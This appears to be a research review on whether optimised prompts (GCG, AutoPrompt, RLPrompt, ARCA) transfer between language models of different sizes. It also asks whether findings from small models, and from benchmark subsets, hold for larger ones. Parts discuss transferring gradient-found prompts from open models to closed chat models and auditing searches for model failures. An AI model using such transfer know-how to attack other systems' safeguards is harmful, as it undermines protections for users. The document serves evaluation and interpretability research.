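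Anchors rely on a new model making its mistakes in the same places as the old ones. Suppose every old model failed on two MMLU questions, one about contract law and one about abstract algebra. The two questions have identical lists of results, all zeros, so they end up in the same group, and one of them may become the anchor for both. If a new model has learned algebra but not law, its answer to that anchor will give it credit for both questions or for neither. IRT doesn't solve this, because when no model has answered a question correctly, we can tell that it is very hard but can't estimate how hard. The questions that every old model got wrong are also the ones where a stronger model has the most room to improve.

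Maia Polo and colleagues tested for this problem. On 40 models specialised for fields such as code, biology or finance, anchors based on old models' answers became clearly less accurate, while those based on IRT became only slightly less accurate. They also chose questions using older models and tested them on the most recent ones, and the average error on MMLU was still below two points. However, this was a mild test, because the recent models all came out within three weeks, between 30 December and 18 January. They expect larger errors after a rapid gain in capabilities or a major change in architecture or training data, and recommend updating the anchors regularly.

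Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran a harder test in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, comparing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled the old ones, taking a random sample of questions and fitting a regression to predict the remaining answers beat most of the methods, including ones that select questions carefully. When the new models were stronger, all methods became markedly less accurate, and few did better than the plain average of a random sample.

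Zhang and colleagues also propose a correction. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) describes it as drawing questions at random and fitting a regression that predicts the new model's answers from those of the old models. Methods of this type average the predictions over the whole benchmark, then adjust the result by the average error on the questions asked. If the old models predict the new model poorly, the adjustment removes most of the bias. The correction consistently beat the plain average, even for stronger models, but the gains were modest and still depended on how similar the models were.

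Later tests also show that the problem gets harder over time, although most of them select whole benchmarks rather than questions. A reduced benchmark for spreadsheet tasks was only partly reliable for later systems, and some predictions were worse than guessing the average score every time. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) points out that new models can differ from old ones as a group, which shifts all the predictions in the same direction. It also shows that missing results make such tests difficult to run. When benchmarks were selected using models from before July 2024, 65 later models had results on the benchmarks that one method picked, but only 12 had results on those that another picked.

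One response is to choose the subset partly from the new model's own answers. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) first gives every model the same small set of questions, then finds the old models whose answers agree best with the new one's and uses them to build a separate subset for it. Another response is to collect a few results from the new model and rely less on earlier models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted benchmark scores for 27 recent models from earlier models' scores and a few of each new model's own. The typical error fell to 4.8 points with five scores from the new model and to 2.6 with ten, and adding a few of these scores helped more than adding further results from old models. For optimised prompts, the equivalent would be to run a few dozen new searches on the larger model. Those searches take the most compute, so researchers often test prompt transfer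 instead.

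## Whether prompts found on one model work on a larger one

If prompts found on a small model also worked on larger ones, researchers could avoid most of the computation needed to search on large models. A short GCG search runs the model on up to 12,800 candidates, while checking a finished prompt takes one run per output. Two studies tested prompts across model sizes and reached opposite conclusions about the direction in which prompts transfer.

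### Opposite findings on Pythia and GPT-2

Melamed and colleagues (2023) used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which differ only in size and were trained on the same data in the same order. For each of 100 HellaSwag sentences, they ran a GCG search on every model and measured the divergence of the resulting prompt on the other six. Prompts found on the smallest model had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the largest. Prompts found on the largest model averaged 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smallest. They concluded that prompts transfer "very well" from large models to small ones, but worse from small to large.

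Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) found the reverse in *RLPROMPT*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small network to generate prompts that scored well when tried on the language model, so the search needed no gradients from the language model. The task was to classify film reviews. Given a review followed by a two-token prompt, the model chose between "great" and "terrible" as the next word. Deng and colleagues tested three sizes of RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, and four of GPT-2, from 82 to 774 million parameters. Prompts from RoBERTa-base were 88.2% accurate on that model and 89.9% on RoBERTa-large. Prompts from GPT-2-large fell from 88.1% to 65.5% on distilGPT-2, the smallest GPT-2 model. (The published grid's caption and axis labels disagree about which side shows the source model. These figures follow the axis labels, which fit the text.) Deng and colleagues suggested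 that prompts could be learned on small models, with less computation, and then used on more powerful ones.

### The choice of baseline

Both studies compared a prompt's score on the receiving model with its score on the source model, but models also differ in how well their own prompts work. On Pythia, the average divergence of a model's own prompts worsens from 13.3 at 70 million parameters to 19.7 at 6.9 billion. In the sentiment task, the score with a model's own prompts improves from 72.2% for distilGPT-2 to 88.1% for GPT-2-large. Moving to a larger model will therefore tend to look harmful in the Pythia study and helpful in the sentiment study, however well the prompts transfer.

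Someone deciding where to run a search needs a different comparison, with the prompts that a search on the receiving model would have found. Write D(s, r) for the average divergence, on receiving model r, of prompts found on source model s. Then the two comparisons are:

against the source model: D(s, r) / D(s, s)

against the receiving model's own prompts: D(s, r) / D(r, r)

The table applies both of them to all 21 pairs of Pythia models. It applies their percentage-point equivalents to the nine pairs within the RoBERTa and GPT-2 families.

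| Measure | Baseline | Small to large | Large to small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence on Pythia (lower is better) | Source model | 1.56 times | 1.02 times |
| Divergence on Pythia | Receiving model's own prompts | 1.25 times | 1.24 times |
| Sentiment accuracy (higher is better) | Source model | 1.4 points higher | 12.8 points lower |
| Sentiment accuracy | Receiving model's own prompts | 6.8 points lower | 4.6 points lower |

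(The Pythia figures are ratios of published averages. Melamed and colleagues averaged the ratios for individual prompts, which can give slightly different results.)

Most of the difference between transferring prompts to a larger model and to a smaller one disappears when they are compared with the receiving model's own prompts. Transferred prompts do worse than those by an average of 6.8 points on larger models and 4.6 points on smaller ones. For example, prompts from RoBERTa-large fall from 90.7% to 76.8% on the smallest RoBERTa, but that model's own prompts only reach 78.5%. The gap between the two averages is weak evidence that direction matters, because results for single pairs of models range from a loss of 0.8 points to a loss of 13.5 on larger models, and from a slight gain to a loss of 10.9 points on smaller ones.

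On Pythia, the difference in size between the models matters more than whether prompts move to a larger or smaller one. Prompts optimised on the largest model have a divergence of 19.7 on that model, compared with 21.4 for prompts from the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 28.5 for prompts from the 70-million-parameter model. This means a typical output is about five times less likely after a prompt from the 1.4-billion model than after one of the largest model's own, and about 6,000 times less likely after a prompt from the 70-million model. Searching on the 1.4-billion model takes roughly a fifth of the computation of searching on the largest, so the loss might be acceptable. However, the published results don't include the fair comparison, which is a search on the largest model with a fifth of the iterations.

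The Pythia prompts were also not very good to begin with. A divergence of 19.7 is nearly double the cut-off that Melamed and colleagues adopted in 2025. The results also include no score for a random string, so it is hard to tell how much effect there was to transfer. Deng and colleagues did include random strings in a second experiment, in which GPT-2 models rewrote restaurant and shop reviews to reverse their sentiment. Every transferred prompt beat the random strings.

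### Fifteen models and a correlation of 0.6

*Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) used AutoPrompt to find five-token prompts for 41 types of fact on each of 15 models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and tried each model's prompts on the other 14. Most transferred prompts were less accurate than the receiving model's own. The average loss was 6.2 percentage points for BERT-base and 14.7 for T5-large, which is seven times as large.

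Across the 15 source models, the average loss had a correlation of 0.6 with the number of parameters, so prompts from larger models tended to transfer less well. Rakotonirina and colleagues call this intriguing and say they have no clear explanation. But with only 15 models, the usual 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.13 to 0.85, or from negligible to very strong. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the models as independent when they come from five families.

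The larger models also tend to be of a different type. The four GPT-2 models, which predict the next token, include the largest model in the study and average nearly 700 million parameters. The six models trained to fill in blanks average 180 million. The task is to fill in blanks, and AutoPrompt worked badly on GPT-2. With prompts found on the same model, the best GPT-2 model answered only 19% of questions correctly, while the fill-in-the-blank models answered between 30% and 50%. The correlation may therefore reflect little more than GPT-2 being a poor source of prompts for this kind of task.

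Nor does it tell us much about direction, because each source model's average combines larger and smaller receiving models. For the largest source, all 14 receiving models are smaller. The detailed results for three source models allow a few comparisons within families:

| Source model | Receiving model | Direction | Change from receiving model's own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | BERT-large | Up | −2.5 points |
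| GPT-2-medium | GPT-2-large | Up | +2.8 points |
| GPT-2-medium | GPT-2-XL | Up | −0.4 points |
| GPT-2-medium | GPT-2 (smallest) | Down | −1.7 points |
| BERT-base | DistilBERT | Down | −14.0 points |
| T5-large | T5-base | Down | −13.0 points |
| T5-large | T5-small | Down | −19.6 points |

These results favour upward transfer, but two of the three upward pairs involve GPT-2 models that answer fewer than one question in five correctly, whether with their own prompts or with those from any of the three source models. Accuracy that low cannot fall by many points. With prompts from BERT-base, the smallest GPT-2 drops from 11.4% to 4.7%, a loss of 6.7 points. With prompts from GPT-2-medium, BERT-base drops from 50.1% to 18.0%, a loss of 32.1 points. The relative losses are similar, at 59% and 64%.

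The measure also affects how well prompts seem to transfer. Divergence changes whenever the probabilities of the target outputs change, and it has no upper limit. Accuracy on film reviews depends only on whether the model gives the correct word, "great" or "terrible", a higher probability than the other, and guessing would be right about half the time. A prompt could therefore lose most of its effect on the probabilities and still classify nearly every review correctly. None of these studies scored the same transferred prompts both ways, so we can't say how much of the difference between their results comes from the measure.

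### Shared words and shared tokenisers

Different models' tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, can divide the same prompt differently. AutoPrompt often joins word fragments into strings such as "slalomgraphers", which BERT and T5 split into different tokens. All Pythia models share a tokeniser, which should make transfer between them easier. Prompts found on BERT-base lost 2.5 points on BERT-large, 7.3 on RoBERTa-base and 9.7 on T5-large, which is consistent with different tokenisers making transfer harder. But RoBERTa and T5 also had different training data from BERT, so the tokeniser may not be the reason.

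A shared tokeniser is evidently not enough for prompts to transfer well between models. RoBERTa uses the same vocabulary as GPT-2, but in the film-review results, prompts from the smallest RoBERTa reached only 59.8% on GPT-2-large. Prompts from RoBERTa-base reached 87.8%, almost as good as the 88.1% from prompts found on GPT-2-large itself.

The content of the prompts seems to matter more. The searches by Deng and colleagues kept returning emphatic words such as "Absolutely", "Totally" and "downright". "Absolutely" alone scored 91.7% on RoBERTa-large and 87.8% on GPT-2-large. Any model trained on English has probably learned that a strong opinion follows "absolutely", so it isn't surprising that this prompt works on both. "Absolutely VERY absolute VERY absolute" did slightly better on RoBERTa-large, at 92.7%, but much worse on GPT-2-large, at 73.8%.

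Prompts made of numerical vectors instead of tokens are an extreme case, because they don't consist of words that both models have seen. Rakotonirina and colleagues copied these vectors directly between models whose internal representations have the same length. The vectors gave between 40% and 49% accuracy on the models they came from, but less than 5% on the models they were copied to, except between a model and its distilled copy (a smaller model trained to imitate it).

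### One model proposes, another selects

A search that uses two models might avoid prompts that work only because of one model's peculiarities. Rakotonirina and colleagues call this mixed training: AutoPrompt uses one model's gradients to propose replacement tokens, then runs another model to select the best one. They paired the best model of each type, judged by how well each model's prompts worked on that same model. They ignored how well the prompts transferred to other models, because someone preparing prompts for future models wouldn't know this in advance.

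| Model that proposes | Model that selects | Average accuracy on all 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 26.9% |
| GPT-2-medium | GPT-2-medium | 18.9% |
| T5-large | T5-large | 18.9% |
| BERT-base | T5-large | 29.5% |
| BERT-base | GPT-2-medium | 27.0% |
| T5-large | GPT-2-medium | 16.0% |

The averages include the models used in the search. Without BERT-base and T5-large, the best pairing still averages 27.4%, compared with 24.7% for BERT-base alone, and it does better on 11 of the 13 remaining models. The exceptions are BERT-large and DistilBERT, both close relatives of BERT-base. But the method depends on the pairing. When GPT-2-medium selected the prompts, BERT-base's proposals did no better than before, and T5-large's did worse than prompts from either model alone.

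The scores are also low in absolute terms. Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would score 26.9%, about the same as BERT-base's prompts and less than three points below the best mixture. That comparison is a little unfair because the guesser has to know which answer is most common, but AutoPrompt can learn this from its training examples. On a harder set of questions that excludes facts one can guess from names, the mixture's lead shrank to 1.8 points.

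Mixed training wouldn't save much computation if the large model selected the candidates, since nearly all the computation in a GCG search goes to testing them. It would take far less if the large model proposed candidates and a small one selected them, but this would still require access to the large model's gradients.

### Prompts from Vicuna on closed models

A gradient-guided search cannot run directly on a closed model, so its prompts have to be found on another model and transferred. Melamed and colleagues found 100 prompts on Vicuna-7B, starting from GPT-4's guesses, and tested them on 13 other models. GPT-4 rated how well each response answered the original prompt, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (faithfully). The table shows nine of the 14 models. Some rows add up to 99, as they do in the published results.

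| Model | Rated 3 | Rated 2 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (source) | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 71 | 24 | 5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 64 | 27 | 8 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 64 | 27 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

Vicuna-7B, the source model, got the top rating on only 71 of the 100 prompts, so GPT-4's 62 doesn't mean that 38 prompts failed to transfer. Without prompts found on the closed models themselves, that 71 is the best baseline available. It is imperfect because a more capable model may earn higher ratings for the same understanding of a prompt, which could explain why Gemini Pro scored above Vicuna-7B. Ratings of each model's answers to the original, readable prompts would have helped to separate general capability from understanding of the optimised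 prompts.

Most of the differences in the ranking are within the margin of error. With 100 prompts per model, two models' counts of top ratings in this range have to differ by about 13 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Eight of the 13 receiving models differ from Vicuna-7B by less than that. Four others, including Claude 3 Sonnet, have 53 or 54 top ratings, and with so many comparisons, those gaps could also be partly due to chance. Only Claude 3 Haiku is clearly worse. All the models received the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt could reveal smaller differences.

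The lowest rating separates the models better. Vicuna-7B failed completely on 7 prompts, GPT-4 on 31 and Claude 3 Haiku on 59. In some of these failures, a cautious chat model may have asked what the user meant, which GPT-4 would presumably have rated as no answer.

Because the searches began from GPT-4's guesses, some of what transfers is ordinary English. For "Give 5 examples of common family values.", the optimised prompt was "letzten bott Five examples ofecommon family valuesily", which most people could also answer. The prompts that began from arbitrary tokens would have been a harder test of transfer.

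### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) reports transfer across a much larger gap in model size. Its algorithm, ARCA, searches jointly for a prompt and an output that show an unwanted behaviour, such as answering French words in English. Prompts that caused a failure on GPT-2 (762 million parameters) often caused similar failures on GPT-3 (175 billion).

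Requiring only a similar failure from the larger model is a much looser criterion than requiring the same output. It suits an auditor who wants to know whether the larger model still has a fault, but it is less useful for studying how models process gibberish. ARCA searches for the output as well as the prompt, so it can settle on outputs that are easy to produce, and these may be easy for other models too. On GPT-2 it found the prompt "Florida governor", which the model completed with "Rick Scott". Jones and colleagues list this as a factual error, but Scott held that office until January 2019, after GPT-2's training data was collected. A model of any size trained on text from those years might give the same answer.

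### Readable prompts

A readable prompt can score higher on a newer model than on the one it was optimised for, yet lose most of its lead over a standard prompt. In *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023) took a prompt beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way", which an earlier automatic search had found on OpenAI's text-davinci-002, and ran it on the newer text-davinci-003. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 43.0% to 61.5%. But accuracy with the standard instruction "Let's think step by step" rose more, from 40.7% to 60.9%, so the optimised prompt's lead fell from 2.3 points to 0.6. On MultiArith, another set of problems, its lead fell from 3.3 points to 1.0.

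The figures for the older model come from the original study, so differences in set-up may have contributed, and the newer model isn't necessarily larger. A new search on text-davinci-003 also worked by rewording prompts, but used GPT-4 to do it. It reached 62.7% on GSM8K and 88.5% on MultiArith. The transferred prompt scored 1.2 points lower on GSM8K and 1.5 points lower on MultiArith. These losses are small, but the search was meant to improve on a stock phrase, and that improvement was also small.

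The review-rewriting experiment by Deng and colleagues shows the same problem with gibberish prompts. On the smallest GPT-2 models, prompts optimised on every size of GPT-2 beat instructions written by people. On the two largest, the human instructions generally beat prompts transferred from other sizes. On a combined score for content, style and fluency, GPT-2-XL averaged 34.7 with random strings, 53.4 with human instructions and 61.4 with prompts optimised on GPT-2-XL itself. Optimisation could therefore improve on human instructions, but this generally required a search on the large model.

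## Whether patterns seen in small models recur in larger ones

Even if prompts optimised on a small model do not transfer to a larger one, new prompts optimised on the larger model may show the same patterns. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina and colleagues based their main analysis on the 208 prompts they found for Pythia-6.9B, but they add in a footnote that "larger autoprompt sets using smaller models led to comparable results".

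Only two of their other five sets, those for Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-1B, fit that description. Both differ from the main set in number of prompts as well as model size, so if a result changed, we couldn't tell which difference caused it. Whether the results changed depends on which ones we compare.

### Removing, replacing and shuffling tokens

Rakotonirina and colleagues tested which of a prompt's ten tokens a model needed to produce the same continuation. They deleted each token in turn, and if any shortened prompt still produced that continuation, they kept it and repeated the process on it. They stopped when every further deletion changed the continuation or only one token remained. This procedure, which they call pruning, can miss tokens that can only be removed together, so it gives a lower bound on how many tokens the model doesn't need.

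Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried 10,000 common tokens at each position in the pruned prompts. On Pythia-6.9B, 76.4% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The mean number of substitutes per token was 303 but the median was 15, because some tokens, which they call fillers, can be replaced by almost anything. Tokens with few substitutes, which they call key tokens, tend to be replaceable by related words, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

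Finally, they shuffled either all of the remaining tokens or all but the last, ten times per prompt. They scored the new continuations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts.

The clearest result is that the last token of the prompt is important on all six models. On Pythia-6.9B, pruning hardly ever removed it, and replacing it almost always ruined the continuation. This is probably because it leads straight into the target text. The pairs it forms with the first token of the continuation are about as common in Pythia's training data as pairs of neighbouring tokens in ordinary text, while most pairs inside the optimised prompts never occur there. On all six models, shuffling the other tokens but leaving the last one in place preserved significantly more of the continuation than shuffling every token. On the five models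 other than Pythia-6.9B, it also preserved more than leaving a random other token in place.

How large the effects are is another matter.

| Model | Prompts with a removable token | 95% interval | Tokens removed, average over all prompts | BLEU, all tokens shuffled | BLEU, last token fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 60% | 58–62% | 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73% | 67–79% | 1.9 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
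| Pythia-12B | 86% | 80–92% | 2.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| OLMo-1B | 60% | 56–64% | 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| OLMo-7B | 60% | 51–69% | 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 27% | 18–36% | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The published average for Pythia-6.9B, 2.6 tokens removed per prompt, is not comparable with the other models' averages because it covers only prompts that lost at least one token. The other five averages must cover all prompts, because OLMo-7B-Instruct's is 0.4, and an average over only shortened prompts would be at least 1. Multiplying 2.6 by the 73.2% of prompts that became shorter gives 1.9. A second calculation confirms this. Digits, punctuation and other non-linguistic tokens make up 46.6% of removed tokens, 24.1% of kept tokens and 28.4% of all tokens, so pruning must have removed about 19% of all tokens. Without the correction, the two largest Pythia models would look almost the same,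 at 2.6 and 2.9.

Rakotonirina and colleagues write in their abstract that a "small but consistent proportion" of tokens can be removed. The result is consistent in that every model has some prompts with unnecessary tokens, but the proportion varies widely, from 4% on OLMo-7B-Instruct to 29% on Pythia-12B.

The effect of model size is not consistent either. In the Pythia family, the share of prompts with a removable token rises by 26 percentage points between 1.4 and 12 billion parameters. In the OLMo family, the share is the same at 1 and 7 billion. The OLMo-7B set is so small that the true change could be up to ten points in either direction, but that is still less than the 13-point rise between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. The Pythia trend also could not continue for long, since a straight line through its three figures would reach 100% at about 18 billion parameters.

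The shuffling scores follow the same pattern as the pruning results, rising with size on Pythia but not on OLMo. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers shuffled prompts that they had already pruned. A shorter prompt has fewer possible orders, so shuffling is more likely to leave it unchanged. With the last token fixed, a three-token prompt has only two orders.

Rakotonirina and colleagues report some findings only for Pythia-6.9B, including the frequencies of token pairs and evidence that changing one token can change the meaning of the continuation to match. In one example, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" turned "the largest city in Arizona" into the largest city in Canada. When a replacement changed just one word of the continuation, the new word was closer in meaning than the old one to the replacement token in 59% of cases and to the original token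 in 48%, a modest difference.

### An apparent convergence on two OPT models

If a larger model processed optimised prompts more like human-written ones, results from small models would exaggerate how strange these prompts are. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that this may happen. They compared the units that each kind of prompt activates in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a model that transform each token's representation separately. For a given prompt template, they counted a unit as active if its value was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects they inserted. For each pair of templates, they then calculated:

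overlap = units active for both templates / units active for at least one

Two templates of the same kind had an average overlap of 33% to 66%, and two of different kinds had 13% to 26%. The overlap between different kinds tended to be higher on OPT-1.3B than on OPT-350M. Kervadec and colleagues infer from this that human and machine-generated prompts may converge in larger models, but they add that this "remains to be further explored".

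On OPT-350M, the words that most strongly activated the units typical of optimised prompts included many programming terms. On OPT-1.3B, they were more ordinary words. Only four units on each model met the criteria for being typical of optimised prompts, but looser criteria that let in more units gave similar results.

Other measurements from the same study do not show clear convergence. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model, and entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The attention score is the percentage of attention values needed to account for 90% of a model's attention, so a lower score means the model concentrates its attention on fewer tokens.

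| Measure | OPT-350M: human, optimised | OPT-1.3B: human, optimised | Difference on the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.5%, 43.4% | 28.8%, 46.1% | Larger |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 600, 40,900 | 400, 30,300 | Slightly larger as a ratio (68 and 76 times) |
| Entropy of the output | 5.0, 4.3 | 4.7, 3.9 | Slightly larger |
| Attention score | 34.4%, 30.0% | 30.8%, 28.7% | Smaller |

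These quantities vary so much from template to template that none of the changes is strong evidence. For example, the accuracy of optimised templates on OPT-1.3B ranges from about 15% to 83%, even excluding the most extreme results. The two columns also cover different sets of facts, because more types of fact met the study's criteria on the larger model.

Another weakness of the overlap is that it depends on how many units are active in total. If two unrelated templates each activated a share f of all units, their expected overlap would be f / (2 − f), which is about 18% if each activates 30% of the units and 25% if each activates 40%. A model with more active units would therefore show more overlap even if it processed the two kinds of prompt no more similarly. To tell whether greater overlap reflects more similar processing or just more active units, one would have to compare the observed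 overlap with this baseline on each model, and use more than two models.

### Probes on 17 models

Melamed and colleagues (2025) used simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish natural from optimised prompts based on a model's internal activations. At each layer, they ranked the last token's activations by how much each one's average differed between the two kinds of prompt, then trained a probe on only the highest-ranked ones. Across the 17 open models, the probes were highly accurate, even when they used few activations.

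This agrees with a result of Kervadec and colleagues, who trained similar classifiers on the two OPT models and tested them on types of fact absent from the training data. Accuracy was well above chance on every layer of both models. The finding that optimised prompts leave a recognisable trace is therefore among the better-replicated ones, at least for models between 135 million and 3 billion parameters.

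Melamed and colleagues report that probes trained to separate natural prompts from random ones performed near chance. This suggests that the probes that detect optimised prompts do not react only to the odd tokens with which many of those prompts end, since random strings should then be recognisable too. The result is surprising, because random text ought to be at least as easy to recognise as optimised prompts.

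The probe results are compatible with the convergence that Kervadec and colleagues suggest. Suppose that human and optimised prompts each activate 1,000 units. If they share 300 of these, the overlap is 18%, and if they share 500, it is 33%. In both cases, each kind of prompt activates at least 500 units that the other does not, and a probe may need just a few of them to tell the prompts apart. Overlap could therefore rise considerably while the accuracy of the probes stayed close to 100%. The studies also differ in nearly every other respect, including the search method, the target outputs and the part of the model measured.

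High accuracy also does not show that a model relies on different mechanisms for the two kinds of prompt, because the activations that best identify an optimised prompt are evidently not always the ones that make it work. Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive activations to zero and checked how much the model's ten most probable next tokens changed. They had expected a larger effect on optimised prompts, but on most layers the effect was about the same for both kinds. How much these activations mattered also depended on the model.

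Three of the model families in that study come in more than one size, so most of the prompts needed for a better test of convergence already exist. Someone would still have to calculate the overlap for each size within a family, along with the baseline. Melamed and colleagues leave the effects of scale to future research.

### What can imitate a size trend

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, and instruction tuning is the clearest example. OLMo-7B-Instruct has the same size and basic design as OLMo-7B, but its share of prompts with a removable token is 33 percentage points lower. That difference is larger than the one between the smallest and largest Pythia models in the table. Someone comparing a small base model with a large chat model could easily mistake the effect of tuning for an effect of size. The internal measurements of Melamed and colleagues also depend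 on tuning. They converted each layer's output into a prediction of the next token and compared the predictions for each natural prompt and its twin. In the tuned models, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and became similar again at the end, while in the base models they tended to differ from the start.

Training data and tokenisers also vary between families. Ten tokens hold less text if a tokeniser splits words into smaller pieces, which could affect how many of the ten are needed. Melamed and colleagues suggest that searches may favour rare tokens because the training data contained too few examples of them, leaving the model more sensitive to them. Which tokens are rare depends on both the tokeniser and the data. The replacement test also differed slightly between the two families, because Rakotonirina and colleagues took the 10,000 most common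 tokens from each family's own training data.

The Pythia models avoid most of these problems because they share their data and tokeniser. But they all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which is about 214 tokens per parameter for Pythia-1.4B and 25 for Pythia-12B. Comparisons within the family therefore cannot separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of how thoroughly it was trained relative to that size.

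The prompts that survive the search may also differ between models. The target continuations in the final sets average 9.4 tokens for Pythia-1.4B, 8.4 for Pythia-6.9B and 7.9 for Pythia-12B. A shorter continuation probably takes fewer prompt tokens to specify, which would leave more tokens to remove. This would produce a rise like the one in the table even if all three models treated a given kind of prompt identically. The three OLMo sets have almost equal averages of 8.3 to 8.5 tokens, and the two base models among them have equal pruning rates. Length can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo-1B and Pythia-6.9B have continuations of nearly the same length but pruning rates of 60% and 73%. Comparing only continuations of equal length would show how much of the Pythia trend remains.

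### One training run per size

Training the same model twice gives two different models, because each run starts from different random parameters and usually processes the data in a different order. A difference between a small model and a larger one might therefore come from this randomness rather than from size. To measure this variation, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) trained nine new versions of each of five small Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, giving ten runs per size including the originals.

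Average accuracy was generally consistent between runs of the same size, but in two of the 50 runs, both at 410 million parameters, the loss jumped suddenly during training and the final model performed worse. A researcher who picked one 410-million-parameter run at random would have had a one-in-five chance of getting one of these, and could have mistaken its unusual behaviour for an effect of size.

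Individual answers varied much more than averages. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, two runs would then give the same answer about 63% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Since a pruning rate is an average, it may well be more stable between runs than any one optimised prompt. Running the searches on all ten 410-million-parameter models would show whether it is. There is no public equivalent at the sizes in the table. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another group trained ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter model but has not released the intermediate versions it analysed.

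In *PolyPythias*, some patterns in small models recurred in larger ones. The researchers used three measures to track how well models represented grammar and meaning during training, and the curves for different model sizes had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. These correlations compare only the shapes of the curves, and larger models still ended up with more information in their representations. The researchers also divided training into phases using statistics from smaller models. Phases based on models of 31, 70 or 160 million parameters accounted for at least 96% of the variation in performance between the ten 410-million-parameter runs, but those based on the 14-million-parameter models accounted for only 18%. Most of the variation between runs came from the two faulty ones, so this mainly tests whether a smaller model can help to identify them.

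Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks in what respect a finding about one model should hold for another. A component in one model might have a counterpart in another that does the same job, appears at the same point in training, sits in the same place, connects to other components in the same way or has similar weights, and any of these can be true without the others.

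Trott tested two of them on attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on at each position. He looked for heads that attend mainly to the previous token, in nine runs at each of four Pythia sizes, again up to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared at a similar time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens, and one curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. Their position was less regular. Even among the 14-million-parameter models, they formed in the third layer in some runs and the fourth in others. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and to a greater degree.

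Trott deliberately chose a simple component and closely related models, reasoning that if findings generalise at all, they should do so there. His distinction between findings about what happens and findings about how much also applies to optimised prompts. The last token was important in all six models that Rakotonirina and colleagues studied, but the share of removable tokens varied enough that the figure for OLMo-7B would have been a poor predictor for both OLMo-7B-Instruct and Pythia-12B.

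### From 12 billion parameters to current models

Pythia-12B is the largest model in any of these analyses of how optimised prompts work. The pruning rate changed greatly between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-12B, a less than ninefold increase in parameters. Developers of leading closed models generally don't disclose their size, but the open model Mistral Large 4 has about 88 times as many parameters as Pythia-12B, or a little over four times as many when counting only those active for each token. Current models have also had far more training and, in most cases, extensive tuning.

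Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that direct search was less successful in safety evaluations on a 20-billion-parameter model than on models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. The three models come from different families, so the difference may not be due to size.

More recent work has not necessarily used larger models. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, worked with a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that they had trained further on short factual questions. They looked for prompts that would lead it to a known answer, and compared methods on 371 pairs of questions and answers. In their view, searches return gibberish because the usual objective takes no account of how probable the prompt itself is. They therefore add a second term:

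minimise −log P(answer | prompt) − log P(prompt)

This explanation does not refer to model size, so it is more likely to generalise than a percentage measured on one model. But the second term was not enough to make GCG's prompts readable, and those found by starting from random tokens were still noticeably less fluent than real questions. Nando Tezoh and colleagues obtained the most fluent prompts with a different method, which starts from a plausible question and repeatedly proposes small edits, accepting each with a probability that depends on the two terms. How garbled an optimised prompt looks therefore depends on the search as well as the objective, and a search that performs differently on a larger model could return more or less garbled prompts.

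## Whether the findings hold for other optimised prompts and for ordinary text

Even for a single model, the prompts in a study are a tiny fraction of the prompts that would have had the same effect. Findings about them may not hold for the rest, or for text that people write.

### Thousands of neighbours for every prompt

The replacement experiment of Rakotonirina and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many other prompts there are. On Pythia-6.9B, a token had 303 harmless substitutes on average, and pruned prompts have about eight tokens, so for each prompt there are on average:

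8.1 × 303 ≈ 2,500 working prompts that differ from it in one token

The true number is probably higher, because the researchers tried only about a fifth of the vocabulary. If any two substitutes at different positions also worked together, there would be another 28 × 303² ≈ 2.6 million prompts with two changed tokens, though some pairs would presumably interfere with each other.

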